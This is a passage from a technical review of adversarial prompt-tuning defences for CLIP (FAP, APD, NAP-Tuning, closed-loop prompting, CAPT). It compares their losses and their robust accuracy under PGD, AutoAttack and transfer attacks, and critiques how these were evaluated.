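FAP trains on at most 16 images per class in its main tests. Zhou and colleagues use two vectors per layer in the first nine layers of each encoder, and start from standard CLIP rather than a robust encoder. Each training step attacks the images with two PGD steps at ε = 1/255. The attack looks for the change that moves the class probabilities furthest from those of the clean image:

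$$x'=\arg\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,p(\cdot\mid z)\big).$$

AdvPT's attack also uses the KL divergence, but on embeddings. FAP applies it to the class probabilities, which depend on the current prompts, so it has to compute new attacks at every step. Training then minimises

$$-\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\,\big[1+\cos\big(f_P(x),f_P(x')\big)\big]\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,p(\cdot\mid x')\big),$$

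where $f_P$ is the image encoder with its prompts. The first term rewards a correct label on the clean image. The KL term rewards giving the attacked image the same class probabilities as the clean one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Only the first term uses the true label, so the attacked image gets the right label only if the clean one does.

The factor in square brackets is unusual because it pushes the clean and attacked embeddings apart during training. It is 2 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Zhou and colleagues found that without this factor, some attacked embeddings stayed very close to the clean ones. They interpreted this as a shortcut in which the training attacks become too weak for the model to learn anything from them.

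This reasoning does not fit well with the measured shifts, which are smaller for FAP than for APD or image prompts alone. A likely explanation is that the factor only multiplies the KL term. Once the predictions for clean and attacked images agree, the KL term is close to zero, so separating the embeddings barely lowers the loss. The factor also has only a small effect on accuracy. In tests on the classes used in training, it raised robust accuracy from 37.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 71.2% to 70.6%.

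Splitting the loss into a clean term and a KL term matters more. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD-100 at ε = 1/255, averaged over 11 datasets, for prompts trained and tested on the same half of each dataset's classes. The ordinary loss is cross-entropy on attacked images.

| Link between the prompts | Loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | Ordinary | 58.0 | 30.7 |
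| Image to text | Ordinary | 58.0 | 30.1 |
| None | Ordinary | 59.0 | 32.4 |
| Text to image | FAP's | 64.8 | 35.3 |
| Image to text (FAP) | FAP's | 70.6 | 39.2 |
| None | FAP's | 70.1 | 39.0 |

With FAP's loss, independent prompts do as well as FAP. Linking the prompts from text to image does worse because training sometimes collapses. Zhou and colleagues observed that in those runs the KL term dropped to zero early while the loss on clean images stayed high. This would happen if the class vectors became identical, which may also explain APT's collapse on standard CLIP. Zhou and colleagues reversed the link to give the text prompt less freedom. But independent text prompts have at least as much freedom as those in the text-to-image design, and they gave stable results with the same loss, so freedom alone can't explain the collapse.

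The next table gives the main few-shot results on ViT-B/32, showing clean accuracy and robust accuracy under the same attack. All classes are in the training data. Undefended CLIP has 61.9% clean accuracy and 4.3% robust accuracy.

| Images per class | Text prompt only | Border and input vectors | Independent | Linked, text to image | FAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0, 3.8 | 32.8, 14.0 | 28.5, 9.0 | 28.2, 8.6 | 35.4, 7.9 |
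| 4 | 56.4, 4.6 | 34.1, 13.1 | 46.7, 18.8 | 44.1, 18.1 | 53.4, 19.6 |
| 8 | 58.7, 5.7 | 34.0, 13.8 | 56.6, 26.6 | 54.7, 25.8 | 62.2, 29.5 |
| 16 | 60.7, 6.4 | 33.6, 14.3 | 58.6, 30.8 | 64.2, 33.0 | 65.3, 34.6 |

With one image per class, FAP loses over 26 points of clean accuracy and gains less than 4 points of robust accuracy. It needs eight images per class to match the clean accuracy of undefended CLIP. Its lead over the other designs with prompts in both encoders comes largely from fewer failed runs. With 16 images per class, for example, independent prompts reach only 15.5% clean accuracy on the satellite images of EuroSAT, where FAP reaches 81.7%. On UCF101 the two designs have the same robust accuracy, and on aircraft images the independent prompts are slightly ahead.

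A robust encoder is still the better starting point at this budget, since APT's text prompt reaches 49.0% on TeCoA's encoder with 16 images per class. FAP's advantage is that it doesn't require fine-tuning the encoder first.

Zhou and colleagues also report that FAP took 0.71 days to train on 1.25% of ImageNet, while a larger version of the border prompt took 49.9 days on the whole dataset. On the same small subset, the border prompt took 0.65 days, so the saving comes from using less data.

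### APD: a clean teacher and an attacked student

FAP uses one set of prompts to classify both clean and attacked images. *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces APD, which instead uses two copies of CLIP, each with its own independent prompts in both encoders. The teacher copy processes only clean images, while the student copy processes only attacked images and learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities, a technique known as distillation. Both start from standard CLIP, and training changes only their prompts.

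A training step has three parts. PGD first attacks the student, with two steps at ε = 1/255, to raise its cross-entropy loss on the true label. The teacher then classifies the clean images, and the student classifies the attacked ones. Finally, each copy updates its prompts to lower its own loss:

$$L_{\text{student}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x'),T(x)\big),$$

$$L_{\text{teacher}}=-\log p_T(y\mid x)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x),S(x')\big).$$

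$T(x)$ and $S(x')$ are the teacher's and the student's class probabilities. The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, which also indicate which wrong classes are close to the correct one. Its loss does not use the true label directly.

The second part of the teacher's loss moves its predictions closer to what the student can match. This helps only when the weight on that part, $\beta$, is small. Luo and colleagues found that robust accuracy peaked at $\beta=0.2$, while clean accuracy declined steadily as $\beta$ rose. At large values, the teacher loses so much accuracy that its predictions become a poor guide for the student. A version whose teacher was trained beforehand and then kept fixed also beat FAP, but by a smaller margin.

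They trained 16 vectors in each of twelve layers, using 16 images per class, and tested on the same 11 datasets at ε = 1/255. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The transfer attack is TI-FGSM, which smooths the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on the model used to compute it.

| Prompts | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, PGD-100 | ViT-B/16, transfer | ViT-L/14, clean | ViT-L/14, PGD-100 | ViT-L/14, transfer |
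|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 74.4 | 3.9 | 31.6 | 82.9 | 38.0 | 64.6 |
| Image only | 73.6 | 39.7 | 60.3 | 75.6 | 48.5 | 64.3 |
| Independent | 71.0 | 43.8 | 59.6 | 78.5 | 69.2 | 72.7 |
| FAP | 75.3 | 45.3 | 59.9 | 78.7 | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| APD | 75.7 | 48.4 | 63.8 | 81.6 | 73.5 | 76.8 |

On ViT-B/16, the image prompts provide most of the robustness. Moving from text prompts to image prompts adds 36 points under PGD-100, and using both adds another 4. Distillation adds 2.6 points with image prompts alone and 4.6 with prompts in both encoders, but it raises the result with a text prompt only from 3.9% to 4.1%.

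The ViT-L/14 figures look too good, probably because PGD worked poorly on this model. For FAP, the white-box attack lowers accuracy by only 3 points more than the transfer attack, and on Food101 the two results are almost equal, at 67.4% and 67.7%. An attack with the exact gradient should do far more damage than one computed on another model. The 38% for a text prompt is also suspicious, since that method uses CLIP's ordinary image encoder. Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on ViT-B/16.

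### PGD and AutoAttack disagree

Zhang and colleagues included these designs in their 2025 re-test, in which the white-box attacker knows the prompts. The table gives average accuracy (%) over 11 datasets on ViT-B/16. PGD-100 and AutoAttack use ε = 1/255, and the transfer attack M-Attack uses ε = 8/255.

| Prompts | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written text | 65.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
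| Image only | 54.4 | 21.0 | 16.4 | 39.4 |
| Independent | 51.1 | 20.5 | 16.6 | 41.9 |
| Linked, text to image | 54.5 | 19.0 | 10.7 | 42.4 |
| FAP | 68.5 | 37.8 | 16.1 | 41.0 |
| APD | 67.5 | 40.7 | 13.6 | 38.6 |

All five designs with image prompts keep some robustness under AutoAttack, whereas AdvPT's text prompt keeps almost none. FAP and APD appear about twice as robust as image prompts alone under PGD, but they are no more robust under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers measured robustness by 57% for FAP and 67% for APD, compared with 22% for image prompts alone, and moves APD from first place to fourth.

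The gap is widest on datasets with fine distinctions between classes. FAP falls from 75.3% to 19.4% on Flowers and from 33.0% to 3.7% on cars. It falls less on the everyday objects of Caltech101, from 67.2% to 54.8%.

The step size is one likely cause. Zhou and colleagues, in their tests of FAP, and Luo and colleagues, in their tests of APD, set the PGD step equal to ε. If such an attack starts from the clean image, each pixel value can only be at its original level or at one end of the permitted range. The attack can't take smaller steps as it nears a good solution, so running 100 steps strengthens it less than one might expect. AutoAttack, by contrast, adjusts its step size. On ImageNet, FAP's robust accuracy was 22.9% under PGD-100, but 14.0% when Zhou and colleagues used just two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

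(Some of AutoAttack's advantage at this budget may come from fractions of a brightness level, which an ordinary image file would round away. Rounding the attacked images before classification would show how much.)

Training may also contribute, because FAP and APD learned from attacks with only two such large steps, and their prompts may have adapted to crude attacks. Zhang and colleagues write that both methods have trouble converging when trained against stronger ones. Their own training uses five PGD steps. If they also trained the three simpler image-prompt designs this way, that would help explain why those designs lose less under AutoAttack. It could also explain the designs' low clean accuracy, which on EuroSAT is 18% to 28%, compared with 48% for the hand-written prompt.

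The attack's loss function seems to matter less, at least in the one test that varies it alone. Eskandar and colleagues replaced cross-entropy in their ten-step attack with a loss based on the margin between classes, and ADAPT's robust accuracy on CIFAR10 fell only from 38.3% to 35.9%. Under AutoAttack it fell to 19.9%. A version with all the weights fine-tuned also dropped, from 53.4% to 34.8%, so the problem is not limited to prompts. It doesn't affect all prompts, either. With a robust encoder at ε = 4/255, APT's shared prompt lost only about 5 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD-100.

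PGD with one fixed setting therefore can't rank these methods. AutoAttack hasn't produced a consistent ranking either. On ViT-B/16, Luo and colleagues found APD 3.4 points ahead of FAP under AutoAttack, while Zhang and colleagues found it 2.5 points behind. Three researchers worked on both papers, so rivalry between groups doesn't explain the difference. On ViT-B/32, all five designs score between 9.9% and 12.7% under AutoAttack. FAP is first and independent prompts are last, although independent prompts came first on ViT-B/16. Differences of two or three points between these methods are too unstable to mean much.

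The M-Attack column supports image prompts more strongly than it supported AdvPT. The attack lowers accuracy by 39.9 points for undefended CLIP, 15.0 for image prompts alone and 27.5 for FAP, so the gain under attack is more than a side effect of higher clean accuracy. These figures still apply only to an attacker who doesn't have the learned prompts.

### What image prompts cost

Training takes much longer than with AdvPT, because each step needs new attacks. When Zhang and colleagues timed training on Pets, FAP took 91 minutes and APD took 95, about three quarters of TeCoA's time. APD's second copy of CLIP adds little time because only the student needs to be attacked.

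Prompts save more storage than time. Eskandar and colleagues trained 820,000 parameters per task, whereas full fine-tuning would require storing a separate copy of 86 million parameters for each task. They note that prompts do not make training or classification faster. Adding sixteen prompt vectors lengthens the sequence in ViT-B/16 from 197 vectors to 213, so classification should be only slightly slower.

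FAP's average clean accuracy is 68.5%, above the hand-written prompt's 65.3%, but only because training on labelled images helps on datasets that CLIP handles badly. Clean accuracy rises from 48.3% to 68.3% on EuroSAT, but falls from 85.8% to 72.5% on Food101 and from 66.7% to 60.1% on ImageNet. AdvPT also trains on labelled images and averages 73.9%, so comparing FAP with AdvPT gives a fairer estimate of the loss in clean accuracy, about 5 points.

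Image prompts are also harder to install. Adding vectors at every layer requires changing the encoder's forward pass, the sequence of computations that turns a picture into an embedding. This can't be done through a service that accepts pictures and returns only embeddings. A text prompt doesn't change the image encoder, and neither does a pixel border, which the defender can add to the picture beforehand.

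Learned prompts inside the image encoder also make embeddings less reusable. An organisation that has stored CLIP embeddings for millions of pictures can apply a new text prompt to all of them immediately. With a new image prompt, it has to run every picture through the encoder again, once for each task that has its own prompt.

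## Correction networks added to the prompts

Image encoders with prompts inside them classify at most a sixth of test images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255, averaged over the usual 11 datasets. In *NAP-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the design of prompt learning rather than to how the prompts are trained. Prompt learning was first used on unattacked images, where the encoder's features are sound and the prompt only has to adapt them to a task. An attack corrupts those features, and Zhang and colleagues argue that neither a better loss function nor prompts in more layers can repair them. Their method keeps the prompts and adds small trainable networks between the encoder's frozen layers to correct the features.

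*TAME*, which shares four researchers with NAP-Tuning, similarly argues that a single prompt has too little capacity to deal with all the damage, which varies from image to image. It therefore mixes several prompts for each image.

The attention formula for image prompts gives some support to both arguments. The prompts' contribution $b_i$ is a weighted average of a few fixed vectors, so with two per layer, as in FAP, it always lies on the line segment between two points. One layer therefore can't subtract damage that points in a different direction for every picture. (Later layers transform the result further, so this limits a single layer more than the whole encoder.)

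### The correction and the loss

Zhang and colleagues define the damage as $\Delta f=f(x')-f(x)$, the difference between the features of the attacked and the clean image. They want a function $\Phi$ that estimates $-\Delta f$ from the attacked features alone, so that

$$f(x)\approx f(x')+\Phi(f(x')).$$

The network that does this is the TokenRefiner, $R$. It has two layers and a residual connection, which adds the input back to the output. For one token $z$ (the vector for an image patch or a piece of text), such a network has the form

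$$R(z)=z+W_2\,\sigma(W_1z+b_1)+b_2,$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are trainable and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. If the added part is zero, the token passes through unchanged, which is the desired behaviour for a clean image. Each transformer layer then receives corrected tokens alongside its prompts:

$$h^{(l)}=\mathrm{Layer}^{(l)}\big(\big[P^{(l)},\,R(h^{(l-1)})\big]\big).$$

The text encoder gets prompts and correction networks too, with their own weights.

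Training uses 16 images per class and attacks each batch with five PGD steps at ε = 1/255. The loss adds the cross-entropy on clean images to a weighted cross-entropy on attacked ones:

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha(t)\,L_{\text{adv}},\qquad \alpha(t)=\frac{\alpha_0}{1+\exp\!\big(-10\,(t/T-0.5)\big)}.$$

Here $t$ is the current epoch, $T=90$ is the total number of epochs and $\alpha_0=5$. The weight starts at 0.03 and reaches 0.38 after a quarter of the training, 2.5 at the halfway point and 4.97 at the end. Training therefore fits the clean images first. Zhang and colleagues chose this order because, they say, the loss on attacked images curves more sharply and has more poor local minima.

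Neither term compares the corrected features with the clean ones. The networks learn whatever change to the tokens produces the right label, whether or not that restores the original features. *NAP-Tuning* reports a smaller shift between clean and attacked embeddings than FAP (1.96 against 3.58), but a network can make two embeddings similar without bringing either back to where plain CLIP would put it. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) trains a residual two-layer network on pairs of perturbed and clean features, which fits the word "correction" better.

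### Results at ε = 1/255

The table gives accuracy in per cent on ViT-B/16. PGD-100 and AutoAttack use ε = 1/255, and the transfer attack M-Attack uses 8/255.

| Dataset | Hand-written prompt, clean | NAP-Tuning, clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 57.6 | 29.6 | 28.3 | 49.8 |
| Caltech101 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| DTD | 44.1 | 59.7 | 38.9 | 38.4 | 42.9 |
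| EuroSAT | 48.3 | 83.0 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 57.3 |
| Aircraft | 24.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 34.1 | 38.7 |
| Food101 | 85.8 | 60.6 | 28.8 | 28.3 | 50.0 |
| Flowers | 70.7 | 96.1 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Pets | 89.1 | 82.4 | 52.1 | 50.7 | 62.6 |
| Cars | 65.6 | 84.6 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 71.3 |
| SUN397 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 57.1 |
| UCF101 | 67.5 | 73.4 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 59.9 |
| Average | 65.3 | 73.5 | 49.9 | 48.9 | 58.8 |

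NAP-Tuning averages 32 points higher under AutoAttack than the next-best design in this comparison, which uses independent prompts in both encoders and averages 16.6%. On ViT-B/32, NAP-Tuning averages 69.1% on clean images, 44.9% under PGD-100, 44.0% under AutoAttack and 53.7% under M-Attack.

Replacing PGD-100 with AutoAttack lowers NAP-Tuning's average by only one point, compared with almost 22 for FAP. A plausible reason for the smaller drop is that NAP-Tuning trains against five-step attacks, whereas FAP trains against attacks with two large steps.

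NAP-Tuning's clean accuracy is on average 8 points higher than the hand-written prompt's, but it is 25 points lower on Food101, 9 on ImageNet and 7 on Pets. AdvPT's text prompt, trained on the same kind of labelled data, reaches 85.0% clean accuracy on Food101, so the defence causes the loss there. The largest gains are on satellite images, aircraft, flowers and cars, where the hand-written prompt does less well. On aircraft, NAP-Tuning classifies 56.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 28.9% for the next best method. The extra networks evidently help to fit the task as well as to resist attacks.

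NAP-Tuning keeps 67% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, while independent prompts keep 32%, so better fitting doesn't explain the AutoAttack result. Under M-Attack, NAP-Tuning keeps 80% and independent prompts keep 82%. Its 17-point lead under M-Attack therefore reflects higher clean accuracy.

### Larger budgets, and whether the attack used the networks

Zhang and colleagues also trained and tested the method on Flowers with larger perturbation budgets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

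| Training ε | Clean | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 96.1 | 86.5 | 67.0 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| 2/255 | 94.2 | 87.2 | 75.3 | 38.1 | 1.3 |
| 4/255 | 87.5 | 79.2 | 75.7 | 55.9 | 11.8 |

The default model, trained at 1/255, has almost no robustness at 8/255. Training at 2/255 looks like the better choice on Flowers. It lowers clean accuracy by 2 points, but it slightly improves robust accuracy even at 1/255 and more than doubles it at 4/255. NAP-Tuning is most robust on Flowers, so these figures are probably better than its average across datasets.

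The bottom of this range helps fill a gap in the paper's threat model. Zhang and colleagues give the attacker both encoders and the text prompt, but don't mention the image prompts or the correction networks. If the test attacks had left these out, the attacks would have been transfer attacks from plain CLIP, and the robust accuracies would be far too high.

At 8/255, accuracy on Flowers is 0.1% under the white-box attack and 76.5% under M-Attack, even though M-Attack's default surrogates include the same public encoder. This gap is hard to explain unless the white-box attack used gradients from the defended model. The training attacks must have used them too, because *NAP-Tuning* defines those attacks on the full model. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the 48.9% was measured against an attacker with full access to the defended model.

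### Which parts matter

Most of the robustness comes from the correction networks in the image encoder. Using them only in the text encoder also helps considerably, and using them in both encoders works best on every dataset tested.

The text-side networks help even though the attacks don't change the text. The text encoder receives the same class names and prompts for every picture, so after training it gives one fixed vector per class and cannot respond to an attack. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the text networks adapt the class vectors dynamically to the corrected image features. A simpler explanation is that the extra weights let training place the class vectors more freely.

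Letting the text side change more during training can also hurt results. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* found that training CLIP's text encoder along with the image encoder made its results significantly worse, and suggests that this distorts the text encoder unnecessarily. Its method is meant for tasks it wasn't trained on, whereas NAP-Tuning is trained and tested on the same classes, where a distorted text encoder does less damage.

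Removing the correction networks made five-step adversarial training collapse. On Flowers, adding a two-layer network raised clean accuracy from 25.8% to 96.1% and robust accuracy from 15.1% to 86.6%. Adding more layers helped little. Zhang and colleagues call the performance without the network near-random, although random guessing among 102 classes would give about 1% accuracy.

This collapse may occur because identical class vectors give a lower loss than separate ones that the attacker can exploit. The same may have happened with APT on standard CLIP. The correction networks avoid the collapse if they reduce the attack's damage enough for separate vectors to give the lower loss. However, independent prompts without correction networks reached 53.6% clean accuracy on Flowers in the main comparison, so the collapse may also depend on the training settings.

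Zhang and colleagues varied the number of learned text vectors from 1 to 16 on ImageNet and Flowers, and accuracy barely changed. The number of layers with prompts mattered more, and using all twelve gave the best average accuracy. On ImageNet, Food101 and SUN397, however, accuracy peaked at an intermediate number of layers, which they attributed to mild overfitting with only 16 images per class.

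The method needs more than one image per class. With only one, it averages 14.1% robust accuracy and 40.6% clean accuracy, compared with 65.3% clean accuracy for the hand-written prompt. Its results are less sensitive to the final weight of the adversarial loss. On Flowers, robust accuracy levels off at a weight of about 2, and clean accuracy stays nearly constant across the weights tested.

### The comparison with TeCoA

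Zhang and colleagues also compared NAP-Tuning with TeCoA, which fine-tunes the image encoder. On ViT-B/32, NAP-Tuning has 69.1% clean accuracy and TeCoA has 36.8%. Under the PGD-100 attack, NAP-Tuning loses 24.2 points and falls to 44.9%, while TeCoA loses only 15.3 points and falls to 21.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the alignment between images and text that CLIP learned in pretraining, and that a frozen encoder with correction networks preserves it.

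This conclusion holds only if both methods had the same training data, and they probably didn't. NAP-Tuning learned from 16 labelled images per class of each dataset. Zhang and colleagues don't state what data TeCoA was trained on for this test. Researchers usually train it on one general dataset and test it on others, as in *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which uses Tiny ImageNet. Liu and colleagues trained TeCoA on ImageNet alone and measured average accuracies of 34.0% on clean images and 20.9% under PGD-10 at ε = 1/255, over ten of the same eleven datasets. Those averages are close to those in *NAP-Tuning*. However, Zhang and colleagues trained TeCoA on Pets when they timed the methods, so they may have trained it on every dataset.

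The TeCoA baseline is weak in either case. In Li and colleagues' tests, at the same ε and model size, a TeCoA encoder had 32.1% robust accuracy with a hand-written prompt and 49.0% with APT's prompt, 4 points above NAP-Tuning. Labelled images from each task thus greatly improve the robust accuracy of TeCoA's encoder too. NAP-Tuning's practical advantage is that it doesn't require fine-tuning the encoder first, though its own training on Pets took four fifths as long as TeCoA's.

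### A loop between the two encoders

The correction networks in NAP-Tuning work separately in each encoder. Closed-loop bidirectional prompting, the 2026 method of Liu and colleagues, passes information between the encoders for every picture. It uses two small networks, $\Phi$ and $\Theta$, in four steps:

1. The text encoder turns "a photo of a {class}" into class vectors $W^{(0)}$. These stay the same for every picture and serve as an anchor, meant to keep the later steps close to what CLIP learned in pretraining.
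2. $\Phi$ turns the class vectors into image prompts, and the image encoder embeds the picture with them: $z^{(0)}=f(x\mid\Phi(W^{(0)}))$.
3. $\Theta$ turns that embedding into a shift of the text prompt's learned vectors. The text encoder then computes new class vectors $W^{(1)}$ for this picture.
4. $\Phi$ makes new image prompts from $W^{(1)}$, and the image encoder embeds the picture again, giving $z^{(1)}$.

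Each class's score is the cosine between $z^{(1)}$ and the class's vector in $W^{(1)}$. The loop can run for more rounds, but the default is one. The method repeats this for 32 random variations of the picture, called views, and averages the scores, giving more weight to views whose embeddings agree with the others.

On ImageNet, this gives 66.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 1/255, compared with 55.2% and 22.3% for FAP. With 16 images per class on the 11 datasets, it averages 72.7% clean accuracy and 65.1% under PGD-100, nearly twice FAP's robust accuracy.

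Liu and colleagues compute the attack through the loop. Their attacker has access to both networks, the prompts and the encoders, and the gradient passes through every step, including the averaging over views. Because the views are random, an attack computed from one set may work poorly on another. Attackers usually handle this with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several random draws at each step. The table shows how much this matters for the models trained on 16 images per class, at ε = 1/255. Values are robust accuracy in per cent.

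| Method and attack | DTD | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, PGD-100 in the main test | 57.6 | 92.0 |
| Closed loop, PGD-100 on the random pipeline, one draw per step | 22.9 | 68.6 |
| Closed loop, the same with four draws per step | 19.3 | 60.4 |
| FAP, PGD-100 | 31.3 | 67.3 |

On both datasets, the closed-loop method scores lower against the adaptive attack than FAP does against PGD-100. FAP's scores would also fall under AutoAttack, so this doesn't show that FAP is more robust, but it does mean that most of the closed-loop method's lead in the main results came from a weak attack. Even with one draw per step, the adaptive attack lowers the method's score on DTD by 35 points. Liu and colleagues say they left the random seed unfixed in that test, so the main attack may have optimised against one fixed set of views that the classifier then didn't use.

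They conclude that misleading gradients don't explain the method's robustness, because it still outperforms R-TPT, another defence that averages over views. With 16 images per class and four draws, it does so by only 2 to 3 points. Outperforming another randomised defence is also a poor test of whether randomness is making the gradients misleading.

The ImageNet-trained model is more robust. With four draws, its accuracy is 28.7% on DTD and 73.1% on Caltech101, down from 39.0% and 86.9% under PGD-10. If its ImageNet accuracy fell proportionally, it would be between 43% and 49%, still about twice FAP's score under PGD-10. Four draws may not be enough, since going from one to four still lowered accuracy by about 6 points on each dataset.

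Running the main attack with eight restarts instead of one also lowers robust accuracy, from 85.2% to 54.9% on Pets and from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD. Some of this drop could be luck rather than better attacks, because each restart also gives a randomised classifier another chance to make a mistake.

The loop contributes little. Running the two networks once in sequence, with the anchor but without the loop, gives 56.7% on DTD and 91.2% on Caltech101 under the main attack, within a point of the full method. Using multiple views contributes far more. On DTD at ε = 4/255, the same trained model scores 10.3% with one view, 19.4% with two and 47.2% with four, with no further gain from using 32.

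They also require a lot of computation. Every view gets its own class vectors, so the text encoder has to process one prompt per class for each view. A picture from DTD, which has 47 classes, requires about 1,500 prompts and takes 0.23 seconds in total. A picture from ImageNet requires 32,000 prompts.

### Whether this is still prompt tuning

Both methods leave CLIP's weights frozen, but adding new layers between the frozen ones can greatly change how the encoder behaves. NAP-Tuning's networks alter every token before the next layer processes it, which comes close to changing the layer itself. The networks can also be large. If each one's hidden layer is 768 wide, the same as the tokens in ViT-B/16, one network has about 1.2 million weights. Twelve of them in the image encoder would have about 14 million, a sixth as many as the encoder itself and over thirty times FAP's total of 0.42 million.

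Such an addition is usually called an adapter. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes the best-known example for CLIP, CLIP-Adapter, which computes new features from the image encoder's output and adds them to the original ones. NAP-Tuning does much the same at every layer inside the encoder, and also keeps prompts. The closed-loop method is closer to prompt tuning, because its networks produce prompts that the encoders process in the ordinary way. Much of its measured robustness comes from averaging over views, which is a form of image processing.

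The label affects which comparisons are fair. *NAP-Tuning* compares its method with prompts that have far fewer trainable weights, so its 32-point lead under AutoAttack can't show whether the gain depends on combining prompts with correction networks. An adapter of the same size, trained on the same five-step attacks without prompts, would be a closer comparison.

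## Keeping robustness on classes and datasets not seen in training

Most tests of learned prompts use new images of the classes in the training data. CLIP can also label classes it wasn't trained on, but after prompt tuning it often fails on class names that a user adds. A shared text prompt $V$ affects the class vector $g(V,c)$ of every class name $c$, but the training loss contains only the names in the training data. Training can therefore worsen the vectors of all other classes without raising the loss.

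To test APT on unseen classes, Chen and colleagues trained prompts on half of the classes in each of the usual 11 datasets, using 16 images per class. They then tested the prompts separately on these base classes and on the remaining, new classes. With TeCoA's ViT-B/32 encoder, APT raised robust accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 4/255 from 14.6% to 27.4% on the base classes, but lowered it from 16.1% to 11.0% on the new ones. Clean accuracy on the new classes fell from 42.2% to 30.1%. On EuroSAT's new classes, it fell to 12.0%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five classes.

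Longer training makes this worse. On Caltech101, the loss on attacked images stayed level for the base classes as training went on, but rose for the new ones. The gap between the losses on attacked and clean images also widened, but only for the new classes. Chen and colleagues call this robust generalization overfitting, to distinguish it from ordinary robust overfitting, in which the loss rises on unseen images of the training classes. Robust generalization overfitting appeared at every learning rate and training length they tried, though its size varied.

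### Changing the classes, the pictures or both

The test with base and new classes changes the classes but not the type of picture. Cross-dataset tests usually train a prompt on ImageNet and apply it to the other ten datasets, which changes both. Distribution-shift tests keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures, using variants such as ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

Prompts trained on ImageNet transfer fairly well. With 16 images per class at ε = 4/255, Chen and colleagues measured 31.5% clean and 11.7% robust accuracy for APT on the ten other datasets, against 33.0% and 10.9% for the hand-written prompt. On four altered versions of ImageNet, APT averaged 23.3% clean and 7.7% robust accuracy, against 23.1% and 6.9%. One likely reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so the loss constrains the prompt in many directions. Another likely reason is that TeCoA had already fitted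 the encoder to ImageNet, leaving less for the learned prompt to change.

Training on a smaller dataset does much more harm. Zhao and colleagues trained APT on all of Caltech101 and tested it on nine other datasets, where it averaged 14.8% clean and 3.4% robust accuracy. In their results, the hand-written prompt averaged 27.4% and 6.7% on the same datasets, so tuning roughly halved both.

### CAPT: frozen CLIP as a guide

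CAPT, short for consistency-guided adversarial prompt tuning, comes from *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024). It puts 16 learned vectors into each of the first nine layers of both encoders and minimises

$$-\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\Big[(1-a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x'),p(\cdot\mid x)\big)+a\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x'),p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

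Here $p$ gives the class probabilities with the learned prompts and $p_0$ those of a frozen CLIP with a hand-written prompt. The weight $\lambda$ is 100. The clean-image term and the first KL term resemble the loss of FAP, which also has prompts in both encoders. The last term, which is new, pulls the prediction for the attacked image towards the frozen model's prediction for the clean image, because the frozen model has not overfitted to the training classes.

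Yang and colleagues intend the weight $a$ to favour whichever model is more reliable on the clean image. Their published formula does the reverse. For a single image it simplifies to

$$a=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)+p_0(y\mid x)}.$$

If the tuned model assigns the correct class a probability of 90% and the frozen model assigns it 10%, then $a=0.9$, and the worse prediction gets nine times the weight of the better one. Either the formula contains an error or the guide works for some other reason.

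The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-100 at ε = 4/255, both in per cent, for prompts trained on ImageNet with 16 images per class.

| Test set | Hand-written | APT | CAPT without the frozen guide | CAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.9, 10.3 | 40.8, 12.3 | 60.5, 18.5 | 61.0, 21.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 32.7, 7.5 | 33.2, 9.0 | 51.0, 14.1 | 51.1, 17.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 17.4, 7.2 | 18.4, 8.0 | 27.3, 15.2 | 27.0, 15.7 |
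| ImageNet-R | 21.5, 5.8 | 22.7, 7.0 | 31.1, 12.4 | 31.5, 13.4 |

The frozen guide adds about 3 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but at most 1 point on drawings and other renditions, which differ most from the training data. In a separate test with 100 training images per class, it adds an average of 2 points across the ten other datasets.

CAPT keeps most of its lead without the guide, and that lead is hard to explain. Chen and colleagues trained FAP on ImageNet from TeCoA's encoder, with the same ε and number of images, and it reached only 40.3% clean and 12.1% robust accuracy. CAPT has more vectors per layer and trains for longer, which may explain some of the difference. But CAPT's prompts, trained only on ImageNet, also raise clean accuracy from 22% to 61% on Food101 and from 10% to 41% on cars, while FAP's prompts barely change accuracy on either dataset. An encoder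 closer to standard CLIP would produce this pattern, although Yang and colleagues state that all the methods they compared share the same encoders.

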